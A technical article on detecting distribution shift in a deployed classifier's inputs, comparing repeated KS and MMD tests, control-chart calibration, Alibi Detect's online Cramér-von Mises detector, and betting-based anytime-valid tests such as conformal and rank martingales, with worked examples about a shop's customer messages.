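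Some teams wait for several alarms before they act. *Steady Continuous Monitoring is (Just Barely) Impossible for Tests of Unbounded Length* (2024) gives the worst case for such rules. If a team requires three alarms among six tests, and each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the probability of acting on false alarms is at most 6δ/3 = 2δ. At the 0.05 level, this bound is 10%, whereas the probability would be 0.2% if the six tests were independent. Overlapping windows raise the true probability towards the worst case because their false alarms occur together.

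### One reference sample for every test

The March messages are a random sample. If their average is slightly too high by chance, every later test compares new messages with the same wrong average, even if the windows don't overlap.

With 10,000 reference messages and 3,000 new ones, 23% of the variance in the difference between the two averages comes from the reference sample. If the March reference average is exactly right, a test of averages at the 0.05 level has a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. If it is off by two of its standard errors, the rate is 13%. The rate is 5% only as an average over all the reference samples the shop might have collected. A larger window of new messages widens the gap between these rates, because the reference then contributes more of the total error. With seven days of new messages, or 21,000, the rates become 0.06% and 29%.

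Factories have the same problem with control charts, which track a measurement and raise an alarm when it leaves set limits. If the data are normally distributed and the true mean and standard deviation are known, a chart with limits at three standard deviations has an average run length of 370, meaning that it takes 370 samples on average to raise a false alarm. In practice, each user estimates the mean and standard deviation from a different reference sample and so gets a different average run length. *On the design of control charts with guaranteed conditional performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) reports that an early recommendation of about 300 reference observations proved far too low. For charts that monitor spread, later work often called for several thousand.

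Does and colleagues favour widening the limits until only a small share of possible reference samples, such as 5% or 10%, would give an average run length below the target. This protects an individual team better than limits that meet the target only on average across reference samples, but shifts are detected somewhat more slowly.

### Correlated inputs

Correlation between inputs can make even the first test invalid. Suppose the March sample and the current sample each contain two messages per customer, and both messages have the same value. The KS test's false-alarm rate at the 0.05 level then rises to 32%. With ten identical messages per customer, it is 99%. Real messages from one customer are less alike, so the effect is smaller, but correlation within sessions and conversations still raises the rate.

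A daily cycle can raise or lower the false alarm rate. Like the weekly cycle, it causes regular false alarms if the window covers only part of the cycle. A window of one whole day contains a fixed mixture of hours, so it varies slightly less than independent draws would, and the test is slightly conservative.

Block permutation partly fixes this. The program shuffles whole blocks of messages, such as all those from one customer, instead of single messages. The shuffled samples then vary as much as the real ones, and the p-value is correct again if the blocks are independent. To account for a daily cycle, the program can swap messages only within the same hour of the day.

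When a storm affects hundreds of customers at once, the blocks have to be whole days, and there may be too few of them. With a reference of 20 days and a window of one day, there are only 21 ways to choose the current day, so the p-value can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048. The shop could raise an alarm at the 0.05 level only if the current day were the most extreme of the 21, and could never raise one after correcting for several coordinates. Block permutation also doesn't correct for overlapping windows or an unlucky reference sample, because these create dependence between tests, and block permutation only accounts for dependence between inputs within a test.

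Ross suggests another approach, which is to model the stream's regular dynamics and then test the model's prediction errors. These errors are independent if the model is right, but a poor model leaves some correlation in them, which still causes false alarms.

### What each remedy controls

A team has to decide which kind of error to limit. The table compares four rules for a shop that runs one KS test every evening. The last column estimates, from the rough guide to sample size, how many more inputs each rule requires on day 365 than an uncorrected test.

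| Rule | What it limits | Level on day 1 | Level on day 365 | KS threshold on day 365 | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | False alarms in each test | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 1× |
| Average run length of 365 days | Average time to a false alarm | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.038 | 1.8× |
| Bonferroni over one year | Chance of any false alarm that year | 0.00014 | 0.00014 | 0.046 | 2.6× |
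| Shrinking budget | Chance of any false alarm, ever | 0.025 | 0.0000004 | 0.058 | 4.2× |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the year's 365 tests. The tests may depend on one another, but each p-value must be valid on its own, and the team must fix the number of tests in advance. If the team continues testing for another year, it must accept another 5% risk of a false alarm.

Giving each test a smaller significance level than the last can limit the overall chance of a false alarm without fixing the number of tests in advance. In the table, test number k gets a level of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). Because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the levels add up to exactly 0.05 over an endless series. However, a shift in the third year has to be larger than one in the first week to cause an alarm. Clinical trials use a version called alpha spending. *Interim Analysis* describes how statisticians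 compute the chance of crossing each limit given that the trial has not crossed an earlier one. This calculation accounts for the overlap between successive tests, so the limits can be less strict than Bonferroni's.

Calibrating a test to an average run length sets how often false alarms occur on average. If the chance of a false alarm is 1/365 each day, whatever happened before, the average wait is a year, but the chance of a false alarm is still 8% in the first 30 days and 63% in the first year. Kojadinovic and Verdier contrast this approach, under which a false alarm is eventually certain, with their own, which limits the total probability of a false alarm over a set period.

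A test with an acceptable average run length can still raise too many false alarms early on. According to *Design and implementation of distribution-free Phase-II charting schemes*, an unrepresentative reference sample can make early false alarms remarkably frequent. The paper proposes choosing limits from a low percentile of the run length instead of the average, which restricts the chance of a false alarm soon after monitoring starts.

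Online false discovery rate control limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The program starts with an error budget, uses a little on each test and regains some with each alarm. If the stream never shifts, every alarm is false, so the program must keep the chance of any alarm at or below the limit, much as with a shrinking budget. After real shifts, it can raise alarms on weaker evidence. At a 5% limit, a month-long strike that causes 30 correct alarms allows about 1.6 false ones, which may be unrelated to the strike. This method suits a company that monitors hundreds of models and wants most of its investigations to be worthwhile. It suits the shop less well, because one long shift can allow more false alarms later.

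The usual guarantees for these online methods also require each p-value to be valid given the results of earlier tests. Overlapping windows violate this requirement badly. In the seven-day example, the chance of a false alarm the evening after a previous false alarm was about 50% rather than 5%. An unlucky reference sample also violates the requirement, since past false alarms make future ones more likely.

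### The online Cramér-von Mises detector in Alibi Detect

Alibi Detect contains a detector that tests after every input and aims for a chosen average run length. Seldon's *Online Cramér-von Mises* presents it as an adaptation of the change-point chart by Ross and Adams. Instead of scanning every possible split, it compares a fixed reference with one or more moving windows. With the documentation's example settings, it works as follows:

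1. The team supplies the reference sample, an expected run time of 150 inputs and window sizes of 20 and 40.
2. The program sets the permitted false-alarm probability at each input to 1/150.
3. It simulates 10,000 streams without a shift. For each, it draws a new reference sample and 79 further values from a normal distribution. Any continuous distribution would do, because the CvM test is distribution-free.
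4. At each input in each simulated stream, it computes the CvM statistic for every full window, standardises it and keeps the larger value.
5. At the 20th input, when the smaller window is full, it sets the threshold so that 1/150 of the streams exceed it. It discards those streams, sets the next threshold from the remaining ones, and continues to the 79th input. About 6,700 streams are left at the end.
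6. In operation, it compares the larger standardised statistic with the threshold for that input. From the 79th input onwards, it uses the last threshold.

Discarding streams in step 5 corrects for the overlap between windows. A real stream that reaches the 21st input without an alarm has already passed a test on nearly the same data, so the program compares it only with simulated streams that have also passed. Cobb and colleagues explain that the thresholds can stop changing after 2W − 1 inputs, where W is the largest window size, because by then every input in the window has been through as many earlier tests as an input in its position ever will.

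Cobb and colleagues tested this kind of calibration with two other statistics, one of them MMD. On simulated data, the average run time was within about 1% of the target, while two earlier detectors were typically off by 15% to 25%. On tissue scans from hospitals, with a target of 5,000 inputs, the average was 4,949. After a switch to scans from a new hospital, detection took 53 inputs on average. These run times are averages over many reference samples or repeated configurations. The inputs were drawn at random, so the results do not show how the detector would perform on correlated inputs.

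The expected run time is measured in inputs. At 3,000 messages a day, the example setting of 150 would give the shop about 20 false alarms a day if it restarted the detector after each one. To average one false alarm a year, the shop would need an expected run time of about 1.1 million inputs. Seldon recommends simulating at least ten times as many streams as the expected run time, which would be 11 million streams here. The program compares every pair of values in each stream, so 10,000 reference messages would require about 10¹⁵ comparisons in total. The shop would have to use a smaller reference sample, as Seldon suggests for demanding configurations, or pass only some of its messages to the detector.

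For several features, the program replaces 1/150 with a stricter level,

$$\beta = 1-\left(1-\frac{1}{150}\right)^{1/d},$$

where d is the number of features. Seldon notes that the run time is accurate only if the features are independent, and otherwise at least as long as requested. But the simulation also has to be large enough. With 768 coordinates, β is about 0.000009, and 10,000 streams are too few to estimate such a rare event. The threshold ends up near the largest simulated value, which by a rough calculation gives independent coordinates about ten times the intended false-alarm rate. A reliable threshold would take more than a million streams.

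In Seldon's source code, the simulation draws a new reference sample for every stream, so the expected run time is an average over reference samples. The expected run time for the shop's own March messages may be much shorter or longer. Cobb and colleagues address this by splitting the team's actual reference data into artificial reference samples and streams. According to Seldon's code, the detector continues from its current state after an alarm until the team resets it.

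### A simulation of 30 days of monitoring

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tried to measure how often common detectors raise false alarms in daily use. Singh simulated 30 days without shift, each with a random batch of 50 to 500 records, using about 30,000 records from Adult Income, a public dataset with 14 features. Singh repeated every setting five times.

The five detectors were KS tests, the population stability index (PSI), MMD, the related least-squares density difference (LSDD), and a classifier trained to tell new records from old ones. PSI raised alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50, on 12.2 days with batches of 150 and on 1.6 days with batches of 200. This is plausible because PSI adds up differences over ten bins, and with 50 records chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18 per feature, close to the fixed threshold of 0.2. With fourteen features,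 there are fourteen chances a day to cross that threshold.

The KS results are much harder to accept. At nine of the ten batch sizes, KS tests raised alarms on an average of 0.2 to 0.4 days out of 30, and at the other they raised none. A single exact test at the 0.05 level would average 1.5 days, and fourteen independent uncorrected tests about 15. Across all batch sizes, the KS tests raised 11 alarms in 1,500 simulated days, compared with about 75 expected from one exact test. Features with few distinct values make the KS test conservative, which may explain part of the shortfall. Singh does not state how the fourteen results combine into one daily alarm, so readers cannot calculate the expected rate.

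Singh concludes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms, but the detailed results show identical corrected and uncorrected counts for KS, MMD and LSDD at every batch size. The most likely explanation is that the program applied the same threshold both times. The paper also gives the corrected level as 0.007, which is 0.05/7, when it should be 0.05/14, or 0.0036. For MMD and LSDD, correcting for the number of features makes little sense because each runs one test on all the features together. The paper also reports that the correction lowers detection rates, but it gives detection results only for the uncorrected versions.

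## Tests that stay valid however long monitoring lasts

A shrinking budget keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%, but each evening's test uses only that evening's messages, so weak evidence from Monday doesn't count on Tuesday. Anytime-valid tests, most of which work by betting, give the same guarantee and accumulate evidence from one message to the next.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

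Suppose the shop knows the exact median of one embedding coordinate for normal messages. A program starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before each message arrives, it bets 20% of its money that the message's value will be above the median. Its money is multiplied by 1.2 if it wins and by 0.8 if it loses. When nothing has changed, both outcomes are equally likely and the average factor is 1, so the game is fair. It stays fair even if the program changes the stake or direction before each bet, as long as those choices depend only on earlier messages.

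The program's wealth measures the evidence against the null hypothesis. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, 84% of messages land above the old median, and the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

$$0.84\ln 1.2 + 0.16\ln 0.8 \approx 0.118$$

per message. The wealth reaches 20 after about 25 messages. A stake of 68% would be best against this particular shift and would need only 12, but it would lose money much faster in normal times.

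Jean Ville proved in 1939 that wealth in a fair game rarely becomes large. If $W_t$ is the wealth after t bets and a is the permitted error probability, then under the null hypothesis

$$P\left(W_t \ge \tfrac{1}{a}\ \text{for some } t\right) \le a.$$

To see why, suppose the program stops as soon as its wealth reaches 1/a. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable, so its expected wealth is still at most 1. If it reaches 1/a with probability p, its expected wealth is at least p/a, so p is at most a. A program that raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it checks after every message, however long it runs.

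Wealth in a fair game is called a test martingale, which is a special case of an e-process. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) defines an e-process as a nonnegative quantity whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1, whatever rule decides when to stop. The argument above uses only these properties, so it applies to every e-process.

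To monitor all 768 coordinates, the shop can run one game on each and raise an alarm when any game reaches 768 × 20 = 15,360. With this threshold, which is again a Bonferroni correction, detecting the one-standard-deviation shift takes 82 messages instead of 25.

Tests based on betting still assume that inputs are independent. If each customer sends ten identical messages, one customer above the median multiplies the wealth by 1.2¹⁰ = 6.2, and two in a row multiply it by 38. The program would then raise a false alarm within its first two customers a quarter of the time.

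### KS bounds for every sample size at once

A team can also keep the KS distance and widen its threshold. For one sample of t values and a known distribution, Howard and Ramdas prove that the probability is at most 5% that the distance ever exceeds

$$0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(et)+8.3}{t}}.$$

The threshold for a test that can be checked at any time is 0.050 at 3,000 messages, compared with 0.025 for a test at one sample size chosen in advance. After a year of messages, the ratio between the two thresholds is still about 2.1. Because the number of inputs needed grows with the square of the threshold, the test that can be checked at any time needs roughly four times as many inputs.

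The shop doesn't know the true distribution, so it also has to allow for error in its March sample. It can split the 5% equally between the two sources of error. The March sample then contributes 0.015 to the threshold and 3,000 new messages contribute 0.052, for a total of 0.066. Only the new messages' contribution shrinks as more arrive.

The larger difficulty is that the bound applies to all messages since monitoring began, so earlier normal messages dilute a later shift. After 30 normal days, the pooled distance would cross the threshold only about 6,000 messages after a sudden shift of one standard deviation. Such bounds also require values with a natural order, so they can't be applied directly to whole embeddings.

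### Betting on pairs of inputs

Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, devised a game for inputs of any kind. It needs two streams that arrive in pairs, $X_t$ and $Y_t$. Before each pair, the program chooses a function g with values between −1/2 and 1/2, and a stake λ. Its wealth is then multiplied by

$$1+\lambda\bigl(g(X_t)-g(Y_t)\bigr).$$

If both streams have the same distribution, g(X) and g(Y) have the same average, so the bet is fair for every choice of g.

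Suppose g is 1/2 for a message about a late delivery and −1/2 for any other, and a strike raises the share of late-delivery messages from 5% to 15%. Then only the new message is about a late delivery in 14% of pairs, and only the normal message is in 4%. With the best stake, 0.54, the wealth reaches 20 after about 105 pairs.

The best g for separating the streams isn't known beforehand, so the program learns one from earlier pairs. In the kernel version, g compares a message's average similarity to past inputs from one stream with its average similarity to past inputs from the other. This makes the test a sequential counterpart of the MMD test, and it needs no shuffling. Shekhar and Ramdas also extend the method to distributions that change over time, provided the two streams change together. That extension would suit a company comparing two live servers with the same daily cycle. The method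 suits the shop less well, because each March message can be paired only once, and 10,000 of them would last a little over three days.

### When the reference absorbs new inputs

Conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, need only one stream. The program ranks each new value among all the values so far, including the reference sample, and records the fraction p that lie below it, with a random adjustment for ties. If nothing has changed, these fractions are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The program can therefore bet on whether p is above or below one half, multiplying its wealth by 1 + η(p − 1/2) for a stake η.

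Every new value then joins the reference, and after a shift this weakens the evidence. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, simulated 100 reference values, 300 normal inputs and then 2,000 inputs with a mean one standard deviation higher. The first shifted inputs exceed 76% of the 400 earlier values on average. By the end, the comparison group contains 400 normal values and 2,000 shifted ones, so the average p is only

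$$\frac{400\times 0.76+2{,}000\times 0.5}{2{,}400}\approx 0.54.$$

A program that hasn't raised an alarm by then gains very little from each further input.

Conformal martingales have the most trouble detecting shifts that come early. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts (2021)* reports 50 runs of them in a label-shift experiment. When the shift was present from the first input, the martingales' wealth didn't grow, because all the inputs came from the same shifted distribution and none looked unusual beside the others. When the shift came slightly later, only a small fraction of runs detected it, even though it lowered accuracy by more than 10%.

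It can be useful for a test to adapt to some shifts without raising an alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses weighted conformal martingales that adapt to mild changes in P(X) while still raising alarms for harmful shifts.

### A fixed reference and its error

Keeping the reference fixed makes the simple game unfair, because a program that adjusts its stakes will learn to profit from any chance error in the March sample. With 10,000 reference values, the average p typically differs from one half by about 0.003. By a rough calculation, a difference of that size leads to a false alarm after about 60,000 messages, or 20 days, if the stake is well chosen.

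Shaer and colleagues correct for this with a charge on every bet. They first compute a band that contains the true distribution function with probability 1 − δ. In its simplest form, the band extends a distance

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

above and below the reference sample's empirical distribution function, where n is the size of the reference sample. Apart from a scaling constant, they multiply the wealth by

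$$1+\eta(p-\tfrac12)-|\eta|\epsilon.$$

If the true function lies inside the band, the charge is at least as large as any profit the reference error could produce.

The charge also makes the test miss small shifts. With 1,000 reference values and δ = 0.1, ε is 0.039, so a shift in the mean of normal data must exceed 0.14 standard deviations, or 0.44 with 100 values, before any bet is profitable on average. Shaer and colleagues prove that their test is certain to eventually detect a lasting shift above this limit, and give an upper bound on the average delay. On corrupted photographs, it detected the shift sooner than the standard conformal martingale once the reference contained about 500 images.

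The 5% limit on false alarms applies only when the band contains the true function. The bound averaged over all reference samples is 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. The real rate can be far lower, and it stayed below 5% in simulations with normal data.

Ties are a more serious problem. In *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, Kuang and Xia (2026) ran the published code on a stream of zeros and ones, each with probability one half, and it raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs. The code computes the fraction of reference values at or below the new one, which is about 0.5 for a zero and 1 for a one, so the average is about 0.75 even though nothing has changed. Embedding coordinates that are often exactly zero could cause the same failure unless the program breaks ties at random.

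### The predictive rank martingale

Kuang and Xia also keep the reference sample fixed, but they need no correction for this because they calculate the exact distribution the next rank would have if nothing had changed.

The n reference values divide the number line into n + 1 intervals. Give a new input rank 1 if it falls below all of them, rank 2 if it falls between the lowest two, and so on up to n + 1. Suppose t − 1 new inputs have arrived, $N_j$ of them with rank j. Together with the reference there are now n + t − 1 values, which leave n + t slots between and beyond them. Under the null hypothesis, the next input is equally likely to fall into any slot, whatever the order of the earlier values. The j-th reference interval contains $N_j$ earlier inputs, which divide it into $N_j+1$ slots. Therefore

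$$P(\text{next rank is } j)=\frac{1+N_j}{n+t}.$$

With three reference values, the first new input has a probability of 1/4 for each of the four ranks. If the first two inputs both have the top rank, the probability that the third does too is (1 + 2)/(3 + 3) = 1/2, and each of the other ranks has probability 1/6. Two high values make it more likely that the three reference values were low by chance.

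The probability that all three new inputs have the top rank is

$$\frac14\times\frac25\times\frac36=\frac1{20}.$$

Random shuffling gives the same answer, 1/20, because only one of the 20 ways to choose which three of the six values belong to the reference puts them all at the bottom. A program that used 1/4 every time would get 1/64 and overstate the evidence threefold.

Kuang and Xia use this rule in a betting game. Before each input, the program divides its money among the ranks. If it puts a fraction $q_j$ on rank j and that rank occurs, its money is multiplied by $q_j$ divided by the probability above. The average factor is 1, so Ville's inequality applies. The program breaks ties at random, which keeps the rule exact for discrete data. In the test with zeros and ones, it raised false alarms in 3.4% of runs.

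### Order and dispersion bets

How the program divides its money determines which shifts it can detect. Kuang and Xia give each position u in the reference, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, a score h(u). The payoff Z is the new input's score minus the score expected under the rank rule. The program multiplies its wealth by 1 + λZ, where λ is the stake. After each input, the Online Newton Step algorithm adjusts λ based on which stakes would have increased its wealth so far.

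The order bet uses

$$h(u)=u-\tfrac12,$$

so it makes money when new inputs tend to be higher than the reference, or lower, once λ has the right sign. With three reference values, the top rank has a payoff of 0.5 on the first input. After it has occurred twice, the expected score has risen and the payoff is only 0.33.

If values scatter more widely around the same centre, high and low scores cancel and the order bet gains nothing on average. The dispersion bet uses

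$$h(u)=|2u-1|-\tfrac12,$$

which is high at both ends and low in the middle. When the standard deviation of normal data grows 1.5-fold, the average payoff is 0 for the order bet and about 0.13 for the dispersion bet, if the reference is large. A team that doesn't know what to expect can start each bet with half of the money and monitor the total. This costs at most a factor of two in wealth compared with the better bet, and the false-alarm guarantee stays the same.

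*Betting on Moments (2026)* similarly extends standard conformal martingales by replacing the straight-line bet with higher-degree polynomials, which respond to changes in moments beyond the mean.

### How quickly the bets detect a shift

Kuang and Xia repeated nine simulations by Shaer and colleagues, running each 1,000 times with 1,000 reference values from a standard normal distribution. For five of the nine settings, the table shows how many shifted inputs each method needed to detect the shift in 80% of runs.

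| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Order bet | Order and dispersion | Shaer and colleagues | Standard conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from the first input | 24 | 27 | 30 | 37 |
| 2, from the first input | 11 | 12 | 13 | 19 |
| 2, after about 200 normal inputs | 27 | 27 | 34 | 38 |
| 2, after about 4,000 normal inputs | 113 | 111 | 147 | 167 |
| Rising by 0.015 per input | 68 | 71 | 77 | 76 |

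In all nine settings, the order bet needed 10% to 23% fewer inputs than the method of Shaer and colleagues. The charge on bets explains much of this difference. For a shift of one standard deviation, the charge reduces an average gain of 0.26 by 0.039, or 15%.

The order bet's advantage over the standard conformal martingale has a different source, and larger bets probably account for much of it. The standard martingale could stake at most 0.5 in these runs, while the order bet's maximum stake was always at least 0.75. Under the rank rule, expected scores follow the new data, so when the shift is there from the start, the order bet's average payoff fades in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t). Evidence fades almost exactly as fast in a reference that absorbs every input.

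Kuang and Xia then tried three symmetric changes: normal data with a 1.5 times larger standard deviation, and two distributions with the same variance as the reference but a different shape. After 1,000 inputs, the dispersion bet and the combination had detected nearly all of these changes, while the order bet, the method of Shaer and colleagues and the standard martingale had detected almost none.

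The differences were largest when the reference samples were very small. Kuang and Xia used CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, and monitored how uncertain an image classifier was about each one. The next table gives the number of severely damaged images needed for 80% detection.

| Clean reference images | Order bet | Order and dispersion | Shaer and colleagues | Standard conformal |
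|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 40 | not within 5,000 | 176 |
| 30 | 23 | 28 | 3,757 | 61 |
| 50 | 20 | 26 | 94 | 40 |

With 20 reference images, the penalty is 0.30, while the average gain cannot exceed 0.5. Shaer and colleagues recommend about 500 reference values, far more than 20, so the comparison mainly matters to teams with very little reference data.

### What a finite reference makes impossible

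A test has power one if it is certain to raise an alarm eventually after a lasting shift. Ramdas shows that such tests exist for the two-sample problem under mild conditions when both samples keep growing, as they do with pairs. Kuang and Xia prove that when the reference sample is fixed, no test can have power one in general if it limits false alarms to level a for every possible distribution.

Suppose the shift is present from the first input and the stream never ends. The program can then learn the new distribution Q perfectly. What it can't learn is whether the reference also came from Q, which would mean that nothing has changed. Only the n reference values bear on that question. The power is therefore at most that of the best test, at level a, for telling from n values whether they came from Q or from the old distribution P. For normal data whose mean moves by μ standard deviations,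 this gives

$$\text{power}\le\Phi\bigl(\sqrt n\,|\mu|-z_a\bigr),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and $z_a$ is 1.645 at the 0.05 level. With 50 reference values and a shift of 0.2,

$$\Phi(\sqrt{50}\times0.2-1.645)=\Phi(-0.231)\approx 0.41.$$

Any method would miss more than half of such shifts, no matter how long it ran. Raising the ceiling to 80% requires about 155 reference values. With the shop's 10,000 March messages, the ceiling is above 99.9% for a shift of 0.05 but only 64% for a shift of 0.02.

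Normal inputs that arrive before the shift also provide information about P. By the same argument, 1,000 of them would raise the ceiling in the first example from 41% to nearly 100%. A small reference is therefore most harmful when the stream differs from it on the first day.

The rank martingale's 5% limit on false alarms applies to the average over reference samples, as in an ordinary test. A 5% limit for every reference sample would be better, but Kuang and Xia prove that a test with this guarantee for all distributions can never have more than 5% power. Suppose normal inputs almost always come from Q, and only very rarely take one of the values in the March sample. The March sample is then extremely unlikely but still possible, so the 5% limit must hold for it too. But a stream from this distribution is nearly indistinguishable from a stream from Q, so the test can't raise an alarm for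 Q much more than 5% of the time either. Shaer and colleagues avoid this result because their guarantee excludes a fraction δ of reference samples.

### Shifts after a long normal period

While the inputs haven't shifted, betting tends to shrink the wealth. With a stake of 20% on values above the median, the logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.0204 per message on average. After one day without a shift it has fallen by 61, so a shift of one standard deviation then takes about 540 messages to detect instead of 25. Shaer and colleagues reduce the loss by skipping bets below a cut-off size, but the best cut-off depends on when the shift will come.

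Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, published a solution in October 2026. They divide the initial money among an endless series of bettors, one for each input. Each bettor keeps its share in cash until its turn comes and then starts to bet. The bettor that starts just after the shift has lost nothing. Its disadvantage is a small initial share, which for the s-th bettor is

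$$\ln 2\left(\frac{1}{\ln(s+1)}-\frac{1}{\ln(s+2)}\right).$$

The shares add up to 1, so the total is the wealth in a single game and Ville's inequality still applies. The shares fall only slightly faster than 1/s. After 30 normal days, the right bettor starts with about 0.00000006 of the money and has to grow it by a factor of 340 million, but because the growth is exponential, this takes only 166 messages.

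Liu and colleagues use the same charged bets as Shaer and colleagues. They treat these bets as a market with three investments: cash, a bet that values will rise, and a bet that they will fall. Each bettor follows a universal portfolio, which averages over all fixed ways of dividing money among the three, weighting each by how much it would have earned. A team therefore doesn't have to set stakes or cut-offs.

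In simulations with a shift of one standard deviation, the method of Shaer and colleagues had a median detection delay of 24 inputs when the shift was immediate and 216 when it followed 4,000 normal inputs. Across the simulated shifts, their method needed 2.0 to 4.2 times as many inputs as the new method after 4,000 normal inputs, but the two were about equally fast for immediate shifts. On damaged photographs that followed 8,000 clean ones, with 1,000 reference images, the new method needed 51 inputs and theirs needed 245.

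Liu and colleagues didn't test the rank martingale. Its delays also grow with the length of the normal period, from 11 inputs to 113 in the first table, and it was at most 23% faster than the method of Shaer and colleagues. The October method is therefore probably faster than the rank martingale for late shifts. The two ideas could be combined, because the rank game also stays fair if bettors start at different times.

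The October method's computing time grows slightly faster than the square of the number of inputs, and its memory use grows with the square. For a year of the shop's messages, the method would need to store on the order of a trillion numbers, so the shop would have to monitor a sample of its messages.

### Limiting how often false alarms happen

If the chance of ever raising a false alarm must stay below 5%, a detector must take longer to detect shifts that happen later, because one that stayed equally sensitive would eventually raise a false alarm. Liu and colleagues prove that this delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the shift, even if the detector knows the distributions before and after the shift exactly.

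A team that accepts occasional false alarms can avoid this growth by limiting their frequency through the average run length. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, show how to do this with bets. A new bettor starts at every input, as in the October method, but each one receives a whole new unit of money. If $L_t$ is the factor by which the t-th bet multiplies wealth, the total is

$$M_t=L_t\,(M_{t-1}+1).$$

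Under the null hypothesis, the expected total never exceeds the number of units the program has received, which is one per input. If the program raises an alarm when the total reaches 1/a, it must have received at least 1/a units on average by then, so the average run length is at least 1/a inputs. To keep false alarms to an average of one a year or fewer, the shop would set the threshold at 1.1 million.

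The next table compares three arrangements of the simple 20% bet by the approximate number of messages needed to detect a rise of one standard deviation, assuming the median is known.

| Normal period before the shift | One bettor from the start | Shares of one unit | A new unit for each message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 34 | 118 |
| 1 day | 540 | 132 | 118 |
| 30 days | 15,600 | 166 | 118 |
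| 1 year | 189,000 | 191 | 118 |

The first two arrangements limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. The third makes a false alarm practically certain in the long run, but its detection delay doesn't depend on when the shift comes. With shares of one unit, detection is faster only for shifts within about the first seven hours. The 5% limit covers only the time until the first alarm, so a team that restarts the program accepts another 5% risk.

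Ramdas considers a requirement that is stricter than an average run length because it also limits early false alarms. The chance of a false alarm within the first n inputs must be at most n divided by the target run length. E-detectors satisfy this requirement.

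## What an alarm does and does not establish

Suppose the shop's test raises an alarm on a Tuesday evening, and a manager concludes that the classifier has become unreliable. That conclusion takes four steps:

1. The current messages and the March messages come from different distributions.
2. The difference comes from the customers, not from how the shop collected or processed the messages.
3. The difference affects something the classifier uses.
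4. The effect makes the classifier less accurate.

The test result is evidence only for step 1, and each step can fail.

### From a significant difference to a worse model

How strongly an alarm supports step 1 depends on how common shifts are. Suppose a shift is present on 10 of every 1,000 evenings, and a test at the 0.05 level has a power of 0.8. The test raises 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only 14% of its alarms are correct. At the 0.001 level, it raises about one false alarm, and if the shifts are large enough to keep the power at 0.8, 89% of its alarms are correct.

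Step 2 fails when the shop's own software creates the difference. Suppose an update stops a program from deleting quoted text in customers' replies. The inputs have changed, and the classifier may get worse, but the customers write as before. The shop should repair the program rather than retrain the classifier. Sampling can also create such a difference, as it may have with the identifier columns in Trendyol's table.

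For step 3, suppose the classifier computes a score for each of ten categories as a weighted sum of the 768 embedding coordinates, then converts the scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the nine independent differences between scores. The embeddings can therefore shift along at least 759 independent directions without changing any prediction, even though KS tests on the coordinates raise alarms.

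Step 4 can fail even when the predictions change. If the classifier correctly labels 90% of delivery messages and 88% of the others, a strike that triples the share of delivery messages raises its accuracy slightly. Rabanser and colleagues found a harmless shift in COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides. They used angles from 0 to 175 degrees as the reference and the remaining angles as new data. Their tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy didn't fall. The difference between MNIST's training and test sixes was also harmless, despite its tiny p-value.

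*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, by Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas, describes a simulation in which whether a shift is harmful depends on its direction. The two classes have normal distributions with means two standard deviations apart, and the classifier is optimal for data in which class 1 makes up 25%. The following figures can be calculated from that description.

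| Share of class 1 in the new data | KS distance from the reference | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 8.7% |
| 25% (no shift) | 0 | 12.7% |
| 40% | 0.10 | 16.7% |
| 75% | 0.34 | 26.0% |

A fall to 10% and a rise to 40% give the same KS distance, but the classifier does better after one and worse after the other. The amount of harm also depends on how hard the task is. In another example, the centres are four standard deviations apart and the share of class 1 falls from 70% to 30%. The KS distance is 0.38, yet the error rate of the best classifier for the old data rises only from 2% to 3%.

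The absence of an alarm doesn't show that the model is reliable, either. If messages about damaged goods are 6% of the total, the shop's new replacements desk lowers the classifier's accuracy by almost six percentage points, but the inputs don't change, so a test on them can't detect the problem.

### Small differences in large samples

With enough inputs, the KS test detects any difference in distribution, and real data from two different months almost never have exactly the same one. With a million inputs in each sample, the KS threshold at the 0.05 level is 0.0019. For normal data, a mean shift of 0.005 standard deviations is enough to reach it. If message length has a standard deviation of 30 words, that shift is 0.15 words. A tiny p-value can therefore come from a trivial difference when the samples are large.

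The team can instead report the distance and raise an alarm only if it exceeds a tolerance by more than chance would explain. With 97.5% probability, the March sample's empirical distribution function is within 0.015 of the true one everywhere. For a day's messages, the corresponding margin is 0.027. If the shop tolerates a true KS distance of up to 0.05, it can raise an alarm when the observed distance exceeds 0.05 + 0.015 + 0.027 = 0.092. When the true distance is within the tolerance, the probability of a false alarm is then at most 5%. More data lowers the threshold toward the tolerance rather than toward zero. With a million inputs in each sample, it would be 0.053.

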